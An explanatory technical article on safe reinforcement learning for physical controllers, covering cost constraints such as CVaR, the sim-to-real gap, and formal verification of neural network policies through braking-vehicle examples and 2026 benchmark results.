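# Safe reinforcement learning in unpredictable conditions: verifying and field-testing learned controllers in physical systems

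## Learned controllers and what it means for them to be safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to produce controllers for walking robots, drones, road vehicles and aircraft. A controller of this kind is software that reads the machine's sensors many times a second and sends commands to its motors, brakes or control surfaces. Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep the machine within stated limits, such as a minimum distance to people or a maximum tilt, while the controller learns and after it enters service.

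The designer of a conventional control law can give a reason for each term in it. The US Federal Aviation Administration observes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that its established techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the system, and that such explanations do not extend readily to a system that learned its task. For a neural network, often the only reason for a particular command is that similar commands earned reward in training. Evidence of safety then has to come from mathematical analysis of the finished controller, statistics over many trials, a monitor that can override the controller, or tests on the real machine. All of these rest on assumptions about operating conditions, and ice, gusts, worn parts or pedestrians can make those assumptions false.

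### From trial and error to a fixed rule

A learning controller works in a loop. At each time step it receives the state of the machine, which for a vehicle might be its speed and the distance to the next obstacle, and issues an action, such as a brake pressure. The machine moves to a new state, and the training program calculates a reward, a number that engineers define to express the task, for example by adding points for progress and deducting them for jerky driving. The policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into control commands. Training starts with a policy that acts almost at random, runs it through many episodes (one might be a drive from start to finish), and adjusts the network's weights so that actions with good long-run results become more likely.

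The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goal of learning is to find the policy with the largest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Krasowski and colleagues also assume that the controller observes the full state with bounded precision and that T does not change over time. A road that freezes overnight violates the assumption of a constant T, because the same brake pressure at the same speed and distance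 now leads to different next states.

Most of the trial and error takes place in simulation. Tangri and Calliess (2026) give two reasons in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. A simulated vehicle can crash any number of times without harm, whereas a real one would have to enter harmful states to learn to avoid them. Simulated experience is also cheaper and often faster by orders of magnitude. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) ran 200 million simulated control steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. A physical robot that takes fifty steps a second would need 46 days of continuous operation to take as many.

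After training, engineers usually freeze the policy by fixing the network's weights, so that it always responds to a given sensor reading in the same way. Earlier tests then still apply to the same policy, although the conditions it operates in may have changed. The FAA calls such a system "learned" AI and reserves "learning" AI for a system that continues to adapt in operation. According to passages from the agency's roadmap in Urban Air Mobility News, the assurance of a learned system can form part of its design and validation. The agency warns, in a passage in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, that a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its "original safety profile".

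Some systems fall between the two. Tangri and Calliess describe a cycle in which engineers train a candidate in simulation, freeze it, test it against data from the machine in service, and then either deploy it or keep the old policy. The policy controlling the machine is always frozen, but engineers replace it from time to time. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) goes further and lets a four-legged robot continue to learn on its own hardware.

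### A braking vehicle and its safe set

Suppose that a vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when its sensors detect an obstacle 40 m ahead, and that the policy commands full braking. If the grip between tyre and road, the friction coefficient, is μ, the vehicle decelerates at μg, where g is 9.81 m/s², and it comes to rest after a distance of

v² / (2μg).

At μ = 0.7, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, this gives a stopping distance of 16.4 m, and the vehicle stops with more than 23 m to spare. At μ = 0.2, on ice, the stopping distance is 57.3 m, and the vehicle reaches the obstacle after about three and a half seconds, still moving at 8.2 m/s, or roughly 30 km/h. The same command, based on the same speed and distance readings, is therefore safe on dry asphalt but may be fatal on ice.

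The safe set is the set of states that satisfy every stated safety limit. Mao and colleagues write it as a list of inequalities, −c < C·s < c, where s is the state and each row of the matrix C corresponds to one limit. For a road vehicle, the limits might apply to lane position and wheel slip. The braking example needs only one condition, that the distance to the obstacle stays above zero.

A machine can be in the safe set at one moment and still be unable to stay there. At 40 m from the obstacle, the vehicle on ice satisfies its limit, yet no braking command will prevent the collision. Krasowski and colleagues therefore identify the states from which at least one verified action keeps the machine in the safe set until the end of the episode. If the vehicle can only brake and not steer away, the obstacle must be more than v²/(2μg) away. This distance changes with the weather because the friction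 coefficient μ does. At 15 m/s, 40 m is enough only where μ is at least 0.29.

A safety claim therefore needs an operating region, meaning the starting states and conditions to which it applies. "The vehicle stops before the obstacle" is not true in general, but basic physics shows that it holds for speeds up to 15 m/s, obstacles detected at 40 m or more, and a friction coefficient of at least 0.3, if braking is instant. The stopping distance is then at most 38.2 m. The claim does not cover a road with a friction coefficient of 0.2. Real machines also brake with some delay, and Mao and colleagues list computation, communication, sampling and actuator response among the sources. At 15 m/s, the remaining 1.8 m allows for a delay of 0.12 seconds.

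### What designers know and do not know

Mao and colleagues sort the influences on a machine's behaviour into three groups. The first is known physics, including Newton's laws and the stopping-distance formula. The second is known unknowns, quantities that designers know are present without knowing their size. The paper's example is Gaussian noise with an unidentified mean and variance. For the vehicle, a known unknown could be the error of the distance sensor, or the grip of asphalt somewhere between wet and dry. The third is unknown unknowns, conditions that nobody listed or modelled before they occurred. Mao and colleagues give the example of freezing rain, which is hard to simulate, hard to predict and short of historical data. They also count the neural network itself as a source of unknown unknowns, because it has an enormous number of parameters and its internal activations are intractable.

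Freezing rain is an awkward example of an unknown unknown, because a team that has written it down has already made it a known unknown. Which of the two a condition is depends on what the designers have considered. A film of diesel oil on a dry road is an unknown unknown until an engineer thinks of it and models it as a low value of μ. This matters for every kind of guarantee, because a designer can bound a known unknown and show that the machine stays safe in the worst case within that bound, but can't bound a condition that has no term in the equations.

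Model mismatch is the difference between the equations or simulator used in design and the behaviour of the real machine. A simulator that uses μ = 0.7 for a road where μ is 0.2 underestimates the stopping distance by 41 m. The sim-to-real gap is the change in a policy's behaviour when it moves from simulator to hardware. In this example, the vehicle stops in simulation but collides on the road. Usage varies. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) calls the mismatch itself the "Sim2Real gap", and robotics researchers also write "reality gap", as in the title of the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025).

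Mismatch and gap are worth distinguishing because one does not always produce the other. If the true grip is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the model is badly wrong, but the vehicle still stops within 23 m and the safety claim holds. The opposite case is more worrying because safety can change while the task still succeeds, and a success rate would not show the change. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robot arms, describes how a policy may still place objects accurately after transfer while exceeding its force limits, or still avoid collisions while losing the margin it needs to recover from a disturbance.

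Verification and field testing are two ways to find out whether a learned controller is safe. Verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every state and disturbance in the operating region. The proof applies to a model of the machine, and Krasowski and colleagues insist that this model be conformant, meaning that it covers every behaviour of the real system that matters for safety, including the effects of noise and of what the designers don't know. Without such a model, they consider provable safety unattainable. Field testing means running the real machine in the conditions of its intended use and recording what happens. It doesn't rely on a model, but the evidence covers only the conditions that occurred during the test, so a summer of trials would provide very little evidence about how a vehicle behaves on ice.

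### Three kinds of safety requirement

Before anyone can verify or test a policy, someone has to specify what it must satisfy. Most of the literature does this with a cost, a signal separate from the reward that the machine incurs when it does something undesirable. In the robot navigation experiments in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the robot incurs a cost of 1 at every time step it spends closer to an obstacle than a danger threshold. The requirement is then a limit on this cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven common formulations, from limits on an average to limits that hold at each step with probability 1.

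Two imaginary policies show the differences. The steady policy passes an obstacle a little too closely once in every episode, at a cost of 1 each time. The gambling policy drives perfectly in 99 episodes out of 100 and collides in the other, at a cost of 100.

**A limit on expected cost.** A Markov decision process with a cost signal and a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. The task is to maximise expected reward subject to

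E[c₀ + γ꜀c₁ + γ꜀²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, γ꜀ is a discount factor for costs, and d is the budget. Leaving discounting aside, both policies have an expected cost of 1 per episode, so no budget of this kind can tell them apart. Discounting makes matters somewhat worse. With γ꜀ = 0.99, a collision a hundred steps into the episode enters the sum with only 37 per cent of its weight.

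**A limit on the tail.** Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst episodes, for example the worst 1 per cent. The measure has its home in finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a formula that makes it practical to compute and to minimise. For an episode cost C and a level α it is

CVaR_α(C) = min over u of { u + E[(C − u)⁺] / (1 − α) },

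where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.99 the division by 1 − α multiplies the expected excess by 100. For the steady policy the minimum lies at u = 1, where there is no excess, and the result is 1. For the gambling policy take any u between 0 and 100. An excess of 100 − u occurs with probability 0.01, so the expression equals u + 100 × 0.01 × (100 − u), which is 100. The 99% tail costs are therefore 1 and 100, and any tail limit between those values accepts the steady policy and rejects the gambling one.

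Value-at-risk, the older measure, is the lowest cost that an episode does not exceed with probability at least α. At 99 per cent it is 1 for the steady policy and 0 for the gambling policy, so a limit on it would favour the policy that has the collisions. The minimisation formula also matters, because the alternative can fail when costs are not continuously distributed, as Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity in 1999. Their alternative, an integral over the tail, would wrongly give 100 for the steady policy, whose cost is always the same. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) extended their theory to distributions that come from scenarios and finite samples, as costs in robot trials do. The level α is also a matter of judgement. The gambling policy has a tail cost of 20 at 95 per cent but only 10 at 90 per cent, because the wider tail averages the collisions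 with more harmless episodes.

The strictest requirement is **a hard limit at every step**, where the cost must stay below a threshold with probability 1. If the threshold is 1, the steady policy passes and the gambling policy fails, even if it collides only once in a million episodes. Both policies fail if the threshold is 0.

| | Steady policy | Gambling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
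| 99% value-at-risk | 1 | 0 |
| 99% CVaR | 1 | 100 |
| Hard limit of 1 at every step | met | violated |

Although hard limits are stricter, expected-cost limits dominate in practice, partly because a controller can learn to meet them from experience, without an explicit model of the machine. Krasowski and colleagues see high potential for such methods where an unsafe action does no major damage. A limit on expected cost can also cap the chance of any violation. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. If a designer counts every unsafe step as 1, without discounting, and holds the expected count to 0.01, the chance of any violation is at most 1 per cent per episode. The steady policy, with one unsafe pass in every episode, would exceed that budget by a factor of a hundred. Expected-cost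 limits are weak mainly when budgets are generous or when the cost function counts one collision the same as a hundred near misses.

Enforcing a hard limit requires a conformant model. Even then, it is often impossible to meet the limit literally, since a pedestrian can step in front of a vehicle that is already too close to stop. Krasowski and colleagues note that practitioners frequently settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count against the controller. A road vehicle claimed to be provably safe may therefore still be involved in collisions, and the value of the claim depends on which collisions the specification allows.

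### Training with a limit in view

The simplest way to make training safer is to subtract a penalty from the reward when something unsafe happens. Suppose that a fast driving style earns 10 points per trip but leads to a collision in one trip out of a hundred, while a cautious style earns 8 and never leads to a collision. With a penalty of 100 per collision, the fast style still earns 9 on average, so training will favour it. Training will favour the cautious style only if the penalty exceeds 200. The engineer who sets the penalty cannot derive this threshold from the safety requirement and does not know the collision rate in advance.

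Krasowski and colleagues describe further problems with rewards designed to encourage safety. A handwritten reward may omit some detail, and the trained policy will exploit the omission. People who teach a reward through feedback struggle to convey rare or conditional constraints. Even with a correct reward, a policy may fail in states unlike those it was trained on, or behave safely without doing its task.

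Lagrangian methods replace the fixed penalty with an adjustable one. The training program looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d),

and changes the multiplier λ as it goes. After each batch of episodes it compares the average cost C̄ with the budget and sets λ to λ + β(C̄ − d), or to zero if that is negative, where β is a small step size. With a budget of 1, an observed average of 3 and β = 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.2, unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive, and the next round of training shifts the policy away from it. If the average falls to 0.5, the multiplier drops by 0.05. The method owes much of its popularity to convenience. As Wachi and colleagues point out, when reward and cost share a discount factor, the long-run value of the combined signal is just the sum of the separate values, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can work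 with it unchanged.

Limiting the tail of the cost distribution requires more than the average cost, because an average doesn't show how bad the worst episodes are. In the method of He and colleagues, a second network estimates the whole distribution of future costs as a series of quantiles, and the penalty on the policy is λ times the average of the upper quantiles. The training program still adjusts the multiplier λ using the average cost observed in each batch of episodes, which it compares with the cost limit and a running estimate of the value-at-risk. Some earlier methods assumed a bell-shaped distribution instead of estimating it, which He and colleagues consider unreliable when extreme costs are common or when costs cluster around several values.

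Domain randomisation deals with model mismatch. The training program repeatedly draws new random values for physical parameters such as mass, friction or motor strength, so the policy has to cope with many slightly different machines. Engineers hope that the real machine resembles one of them. The technique has become the standard tool for moving policies from simulation to hardware because it is easy to add to existing training software and simulators can run thousands of variants in parallel.

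### Why a limit that holds in training may fail afterwards

Lagrangian training tends to leave no margin below the cost limit d. When the expected cost falls below d, the multiplier decreases, and the policy drifts back towards the limit if safer behaviour earns less reward. Training that works as intended therefore ends with an expected cost close to d, and a small deterioration in performance on the real machine is enough to push the cost over the limit.

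Domain randomisation does not supply the missing margin, because it limits only the average cost over simulated worlds. Suppose grip is 0.7 in 95 per cent of those worlds and 0.2 in the rest, a collision has a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost is 0.1. A policy that always approaches at 15 m/s and brakes at 40 m collides only in the low-grip worlds, so its average cost is 0.05 and it satisfies the limit. On a real icy road, it collides every time. If simulated grip ranges only from 0.5 to 0.9, no collisions occur in training, so the problem goes undetected.

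A bound by As and colleagues makes the dependence on mismatch exact:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average mismatch.

The mismatch is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of next states that the simulator predicts and the distribution that the real machine produces, taken over the states that the policy visits in simulation. L measures how steeply the future cost rises with small changes in the state. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, which reflects how small errors at each step accumulate over an episode. To rely on the bound, an engineer would need to know the mismatch, which depends on behaviour of the real machine that the simulator fails to capture.

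The same team showed the effect on hardware. They trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, then ran each policy on the real machine, five times on the car and ten times on the robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but violated it by a wide margin on both machines. The same thing happened on the robot when the team repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. The trials were few, and the team was comparing domain randomisation with its own method, but two different machines and two algorithms gave the same result, and the bound explains how it can arise.

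Their own method, SPiDR, adds a penalty to the cost wherever several randomised simulators disagree about the next state, and with it both machines stayed within the limit. The team proves that the limit also holds on the real machine if the penalty is at least as large as the worst mismatch between simulation and reality. Disagreement is a reasonable proxy for that mismatch as long as the real machine is similar to the simulated ones. It fails when every simulator omits the same hazard. If none of them includes ice, for example, they all predict that the vehicle will stop, and the penalty is zero where the danger is greatest. The guarantee also concerns expected cost, so it would not distinguish the steady policy from the gambling one.

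According to He and colleagues, a tail limit in training is only a statistical signal, and a policy with a low average cost or a favourable CVaR may still issue unsafe commands when sensor error makes its observations slightly wrong. They leave sensor error out of training and use verification to examine its effect on the finished policy.

The frozen policy also does not enforce the limit while the machine runs, because the multiplier and the budget belong to the training program. The policy is a network that maps readings to commands. Nothing checks the cost of those commands unless engineers add a monitor or a backup controller (a simpler controller, designed only for safety, that takes over from the policy). Someone still has to decide whether to put this policy on this machine. According to Tangri and Calliess, people currently base that decision either on unquantified judgement or on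 trials of the same policy whose safety is in doubt.

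## Mathematical proofs about a trained policy

A frozen policy is a fixed mathematical function, so anyone who has its weights can calculate what it will do. The most common kind of network only multiplies, adds and sets negative numbers to zero. This makes it possible to prove statements about all of its commands, including those that no trial has produced.

An open-loop proof covers only the network. For example, it can show that the steering command stays within 0.3 radians for every sensor reading in a stated range. A closed-loop proof also covers the machine that the network controls, and shows that the machine stays in the safe set for a stated time from every starting state in the operating region. Only a closed-loop proof can rule out a collision. Both kinds depend on calculating a reachable set, which is the set of all outputs or states that can result from given inputs and disturbances.

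### Bounds on the output of a network

Verification tools pass a whole range of sensor readings through a network in one calculation, whereas testing the network at even a million individual readings leaves infinitely many untested. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, records only the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network can take.

A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough to work by hand:

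y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the safety limit is y ≤ 1.5. Each hidden unit can take any value from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum, and the limit remains unproved. In fact the network computes the absolute value of x. Its true range is 0 to 1, and the limit holds with room to spare. The error arises because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both units share the same input. The unit ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1, where ReLU(−x) is 0.

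Splitting the input at 0 removes the error. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same result, and together they give the exact range. Verification tools automate this with "branch and bound", which repeatedly splits wherever the bounds are too loose. The computation required can grow very fast because every unit that may be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so a layer of 26 such units has up to 67 million. The general problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, so no known algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case.

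Another remedy is to keep a formula in x instead of a bare interval. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval for the remaining error, and it must satisfy the condition that the true value lies within polynomial plus interval for every input in the range. On the range from −1 to 1,

- ReLU(x) lies in x/2 + [0, 0.5], and
- ReLU(−x) lies in −x/2 + [0, 0.5].

When the tool adds the two, x/2 and −x/2 cancel, leaving the exact range, [0, 1], without any splitting. In a larger network, the terms cancel only partially, and the error intervals build up from layer to layer. Linear bounds work similarly, with one straight line above each unit's output and another below it.

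All of these methods calculate a range that may be too wide but never too narrow, so if the range lies inside the limit, the limit holds. If it doesn't, the result is "unknown" until the tool tightens the bounds or finds an input that breaks the limit. The field puts a lot of weight on avoiding wrong answers, as the scoring rules of the main annual competition for such tools show. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

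### Following the machine through time

For a closed-loop proof, the tool has to alternate between the network and a model of the machine. If Xₖ is the set of states that the machine can occupy after k steps, the next set is

Xₖ₊₁ = { f(x, π(x), w) : x in Xₖ, w in W },

where π is the policy, f is the model, and w is a disturbance, such as a gust, from a stated range W. Exact sets are intractable for nonlinear machines under network control, according to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), so tools compute larger sets instead. The proof succeeds if each computed set contains the true one and none of them, up to the last step, includes an unsafe state.

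Errors accumulate over time as well as over layers. For example, if a machine has a single state x, the policy commands u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u, then the true state halves at every step. Starting from the range −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for u and −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, the calculated range is about −58 to 58, while the true state lies within 0.001 of zero.

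*Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes "concrete" reachability, which passes only intervals from one step to the next, from "symbolic" reachability, which carries linear formulas in the starting state and the disturbances. In the example, a symbolic method would simplify x − x/2 to x/2 and track the state exactly. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early closed-loop tools often had large errors of this sort.

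### Certificates for unlimited time

A reachability proof ends at its last step. A certificate can cover unlimited time, because it rests on a condition that the machine satisfies at every single step. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative at the next step, whatever disturbance in the stated range occurs.

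A machine that starts on the safe side of the barrier can then never cross it. For the braking vehicle, let d be the distance to the obstacle and let B = v²/(2μg) − d, the stopping distance minus the available distance. B is positive in any collision, since d is then zero and v is not. If the vehicle brakes fully and the actual grip is μ′, B changes at a rate of v(1 − μ′/μ), so it never rises if the road has at least the assumed grip μ. If the designer assumed 0.3 but the road has 0.2, B initially rises by 5 m per second at 15 m/s. The vehicle that started 40 m away with 1.8 m to spare uses up this margin in less than 0.4 seconds, about three seconds before it hits the obstacle.

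A Lyapunov certificate is a function V that is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. The machine then approaches the target and cannot leave any region V ≤ c once it is inside. The hand-worked network can serve as V for the machine whose state x halves at every step, because the network computes |x|, which also halves. If a disturbance of up to 0.5 acts at each step, V may not decrease near the target, but a machine that starts with |x| ≤ 1 still never leaves that range. A disturbance of 0.6 can push it from 1 to 1.1.

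Engineers often train the certificate as a second network and then verify its conditions with the tools described above. Certificates are hard to find, and *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) describes proving that a machine never leaves a set of states as extremely challenging for anything beyond the simplest dynamics. Engineers also use barrier functions to correct a policy's commands while the machine runs.

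### What verification tools could handle in 2026

The networks in the 2026 competition range from 100 parameters to 138 million, according to Ladner and colleagues. The largest is an image classifier, and the smallest belong to a benchmark that tests the verifiers themselves. A benchmark on Lyapunov stability uses a network with 275 parameters, and one on certificates for control systems uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000. The networks in a well-known set for aircraft collision avoidance each have 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Researchers proposed these problems for the competition, and the tools did not necessarily solve all of them.

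Parameter counts are also a poor guide to how hard a controller is to verify, because the proof must cover repeated passes through the network. A proof about a classifier covers one pass, while a five-second proof about a controller that issues ten commands a second covers 50, with a model of the machine linking each pass to the next.

Sasaki and colleagues compare tools on this closed-loop problem. In 2026 four tools took part, with 12 benchmarks and machines of up to 12 state variables. Engineers had trained most of the controllers to imitate an existing control method, and the report mentions reinforcement learning only for a docking spacecraft and a navigating robot. With CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, its developers obtained these results, among others:

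| Benchmark | Hidden layers of the controller | Result with CORA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 5 layers of 20 units | proved | 3 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 3 layers of 64 units | proved | 33 s |
| Cart-pole, 10 s | not stated | proved for a reduced starting region | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | 2 layers of 256 units | unknown | 95 s |

The docking controller has about 68,000 parameters. Its simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated reachable set grew without limit, much as the interval from −58 to 58 did above. For the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, the developers had to shrink the range of each of the four starting variables to 40 per cent of its original width, leaving 2.6 per cent of the original region. The cruise-control proof also covers a narrow operating region. The vehicle starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and the car ahead is about 80 to 100 m away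 when that car slows down.

### Verified commands for a navigation robot

He and colleagues applied Taylor models to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Their method, VIA, applies a tail limit during training, here on the worst 10 per cent of episodes. It then calculates which commands the frozen network can issue when its sensor readings are slightly wrong. In simulation, a small wheeled robot crosses a 10 m by 10 m arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. The policy reads 20 laser distances, the distance and direction to the goal, its own previous commands and a running cost budget, and sets a forward speed and a turning rate. Coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle incurs a cost, and a distance of 0.4 m counts as a collision. The team kept the hidden layers to 26 units because Taylor models require compact networks.

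The verification covers every state along recorded runs. For each state, a tool called POLAR computes guaranteed bounds on the speed and turning rate when each reading can vary by up to 0.01. The team then simulates the robot's motion for one control interval under nine commands, which combine the lowest, middle and highest values of each quantity within these bounds. A state counts as safe if none of the nine commands leads to a collision. The safety rate is the proportion of evaluated states that pass.

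The method proves only the bounds on the commands. He and colleagues state that the collision check is a sampled test, not a formal proof of closed-loop safety. They set the error of 0.01 to match a noise setting in the training algorithm, and they report no measurement of a real scanner's error. Verifying each state takes 2.5 seconds on average, so the method suits analysis before deployment but is too slow to supervise a moving robot.

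The team compared VIA with six other methods, all on the same underlying learning algorithm:

| Method | Cost limit in training | Success | Collisions | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | tail | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| RCPO | expected cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | tail | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| TD7 | none | 78.0% | 12.0% | not reported | 95.1% |
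| TD3 | none | 76.7% | 15.0% | not reported | 98.4% |
| CVaR-CPO | tail | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | expected cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |

RCPO has the lowest average cost, so it would rank as the safest method in a conventional evaluation. VIA has a higher average cost but also a higher safety rate and fewer collisions. He et al. conclude that average cost alone is not enough to judge safety. The difference in cost is weak evidence for this, because both methods' costs vary by about 1.5 between training runs, several times the difference between them. The 1.7 percentage point difference in safety rate is larger than the variation in that rate.

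The same figures are a reason for caution about the safety rate. TD3, which trains without any safety limit, has the second-highest safety rate but collides almost four times as often as RCPO. Because an episode ends at the collision, a policy can behave well in nearly every state it visits and still crash regularly. Stricter tail limits also did not raise the safety rate steadily. As the limit moved from the worst 90 per cent of episodes to the worst 50 and then the worst 10 per cent, success rose from 86.0 to 90.0 and then 98.3 per cent, but the safety rate fell from 98.7 to 97.6 per cent before rising to 99.1 per cent.

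He and colleagues ran the VIA policy on a Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled research robot, in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulation. Over 500 trials, success fell from 98.3 to 90.0 per cent and collisions rose from 1.7 to 8.0 per cent. The safety rate barely changed, from 99.1 to 99.2 per cent. The ranges of possible commands stayed about as narrow as before, at 0.020 metres per second for speed and 0.099 radians per second for turning.

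A policy can have a safety rate of 99 per cent and still collide in one run out of twelve, because the rate is the percentage of evaluated states at which its action passes the check, not the percentage of runs without a collision. The reported verification times imply about 90 states per run, so if 0.8 per cent of states fail the check, 100 runs contain around 70 failing states, but only 8 collisions. The collision check also relies on a simple model of the robot's motion, whereas He and colleagues attribute the drop in success to the harder conditions on the real robot, including sensor noise and actuation delays. The trial therefore supports the claim that the policy's commands remained insensitive to small sensor errors, but not the claim that the robot was as safe in the laboratory as in simulation.

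### Training policies that are easier to verify

How a policy is trained affects how hard it is to prove anything about it. In the navigation benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, two controllers of the same size steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify it. The other was trained on sets of uncertain states instead of single points, and verifying it took 2.3 seconds.

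In 2024, Wu and colleagues built verification into training. Their method trains a controller to be provably safe for a small number of steps, then gradually increases that number. At each stage, it also trains on stored states that violated safety or came close. If one controller cannot cover all starting states, the method keeps it for the states it covers and trains another for the rest. In tests on two driving tasks and three drone tasks, it verified safety over horizons up to ten times longer than earlier methods did. In one drone task, the obstacles moved in a known way.

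These proofs model the machine's dynamics as a known neural network. Wu and colleagues justify this by noting that such networks can represent many dynamical systems exactly or approximately. If the network is only an approximation, the designer has to add a bound on the difference between the network and the machine before the proof applies to the machine itself.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neural network with a decision tree, which chooses a command by comparing the state with a series of thresholds. The thresholds divide a box of states into smaller boxes with one command each, so the verifier can compute the policy's choices exactly and only has to approximate the machine's equations. If a box leaves the safe set, the program traces it back several steps and starts half of the next training episodes from there. This concentrates training on situations that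 ordinary episodes might never include.

On the cart-pole, this raised the number of steps with proven safety from an average of 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same procedure without the traced-back starting states reached at least 85.2. No run was proven safe for the full 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. Average task performance fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On a second task, in which an underpowered car must swing out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for every starting position, compared with 46 of 60 without the traced-back states. That proof shows that the car reaches the hilltop within 200 steps, so it guarantees task success more than safety. All of the work took place in simulation with known equations.

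König and colleagues also show that testing can miss rare failures. They selected six tree-based cart-pole policies with near-perfect scores and could not verify any of them for 200 steps. One of these policies failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a starting state that leads to failure.

### When the machine departs from the model

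Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, show when a proof about a model carries over to a learning controller. They start with a cautious controller that permits several actions in each state, for example braking at any time but accelerating only when the gap is large enough. An engineer proves with a theorem prover that every sequence of permitted actions keeps the modelled machine safe. At each step, software derived from the proof checks whether the proposed action is permitted and whether the machine's last movement agrees with the model's equations. As long as the movements agree, the learner may choose only permitted actions. If a movement disagrees, the learner may try anything, because the proof is no longer a reason to prefer the permitted actions.

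By the theorem, every state the controller reaches during and after training is safe if the environment is "accurately modeled". An environment is accurately modeled if, after any permitted action in any state, the real next state is one the equations allow. Fulton and Platzer also assume that the controller observes the full state directly.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. Without modelling errors, the safe controller crashed from none of the 12,848 starting states, while ordinary reinforcement learning crashed from 10,492 of them after 100,000 training steps. But the safe controller was not very useful, because it lost the car ahead from 12,375 starting states and followed it steadily from only 473. They then added a random disturbance that the equations did not allow for, moving the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5 per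 cent. The controller now crashed from between three and seven starting states, depending on the length of training. In a further experiment, it crashed from 41 when the probability was 50 per cent. The guarantee of zero crashes no longer held once the model was violated, although the number of crashes rose slowly. A small violation can be harmless in practice, but the theorem gives no bound on the harm it might cause.

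### The premises of a safety argument

A closed-loop proof supports a claim about a real machine only together with four premises:

1. The model contains reality: every movement of the machine and its surroundings is one that the model allows.
2. Sensor error is bounded: every reading is within a stated distance of the truth.
3. The specification is right: a machine that meets the written limits is safe in the sense that matters to people.
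4. The deployed code is what the tool verified.

If all four hold and the machine starts inside the operating region, it stays safe for the period the proof covers. If any of them is false, the proof is still correct for the model, but it no longer gives a reason to expect the machine to stay safe, even though the machine may do so.

| Premise | Ice | Failed sensor | Unlisted object |
|---|---|---|---|
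| Model contains reality | broken, unless the grip range includes ice | holds | broken, if the model has no such object |
| Sensor error is bounded | may break, since locked wheels distort the speed reading | broken | broken, if the sensor misses the object |
| Specification is right | holds | holds | broken, if the limits name only listed objects |
| Deployed code is verified code | holds | holds | holds |

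The cruise-control benchmark does not cover icy roads. Its equations include air drag but not tyre grip, so a commanded deceleration always takes effect, and none of its starting conditions or disturbances represents ice. A designer can add grip as a variable with a range, but if that range includes ice, the car may need a larger gap or a lower speed.

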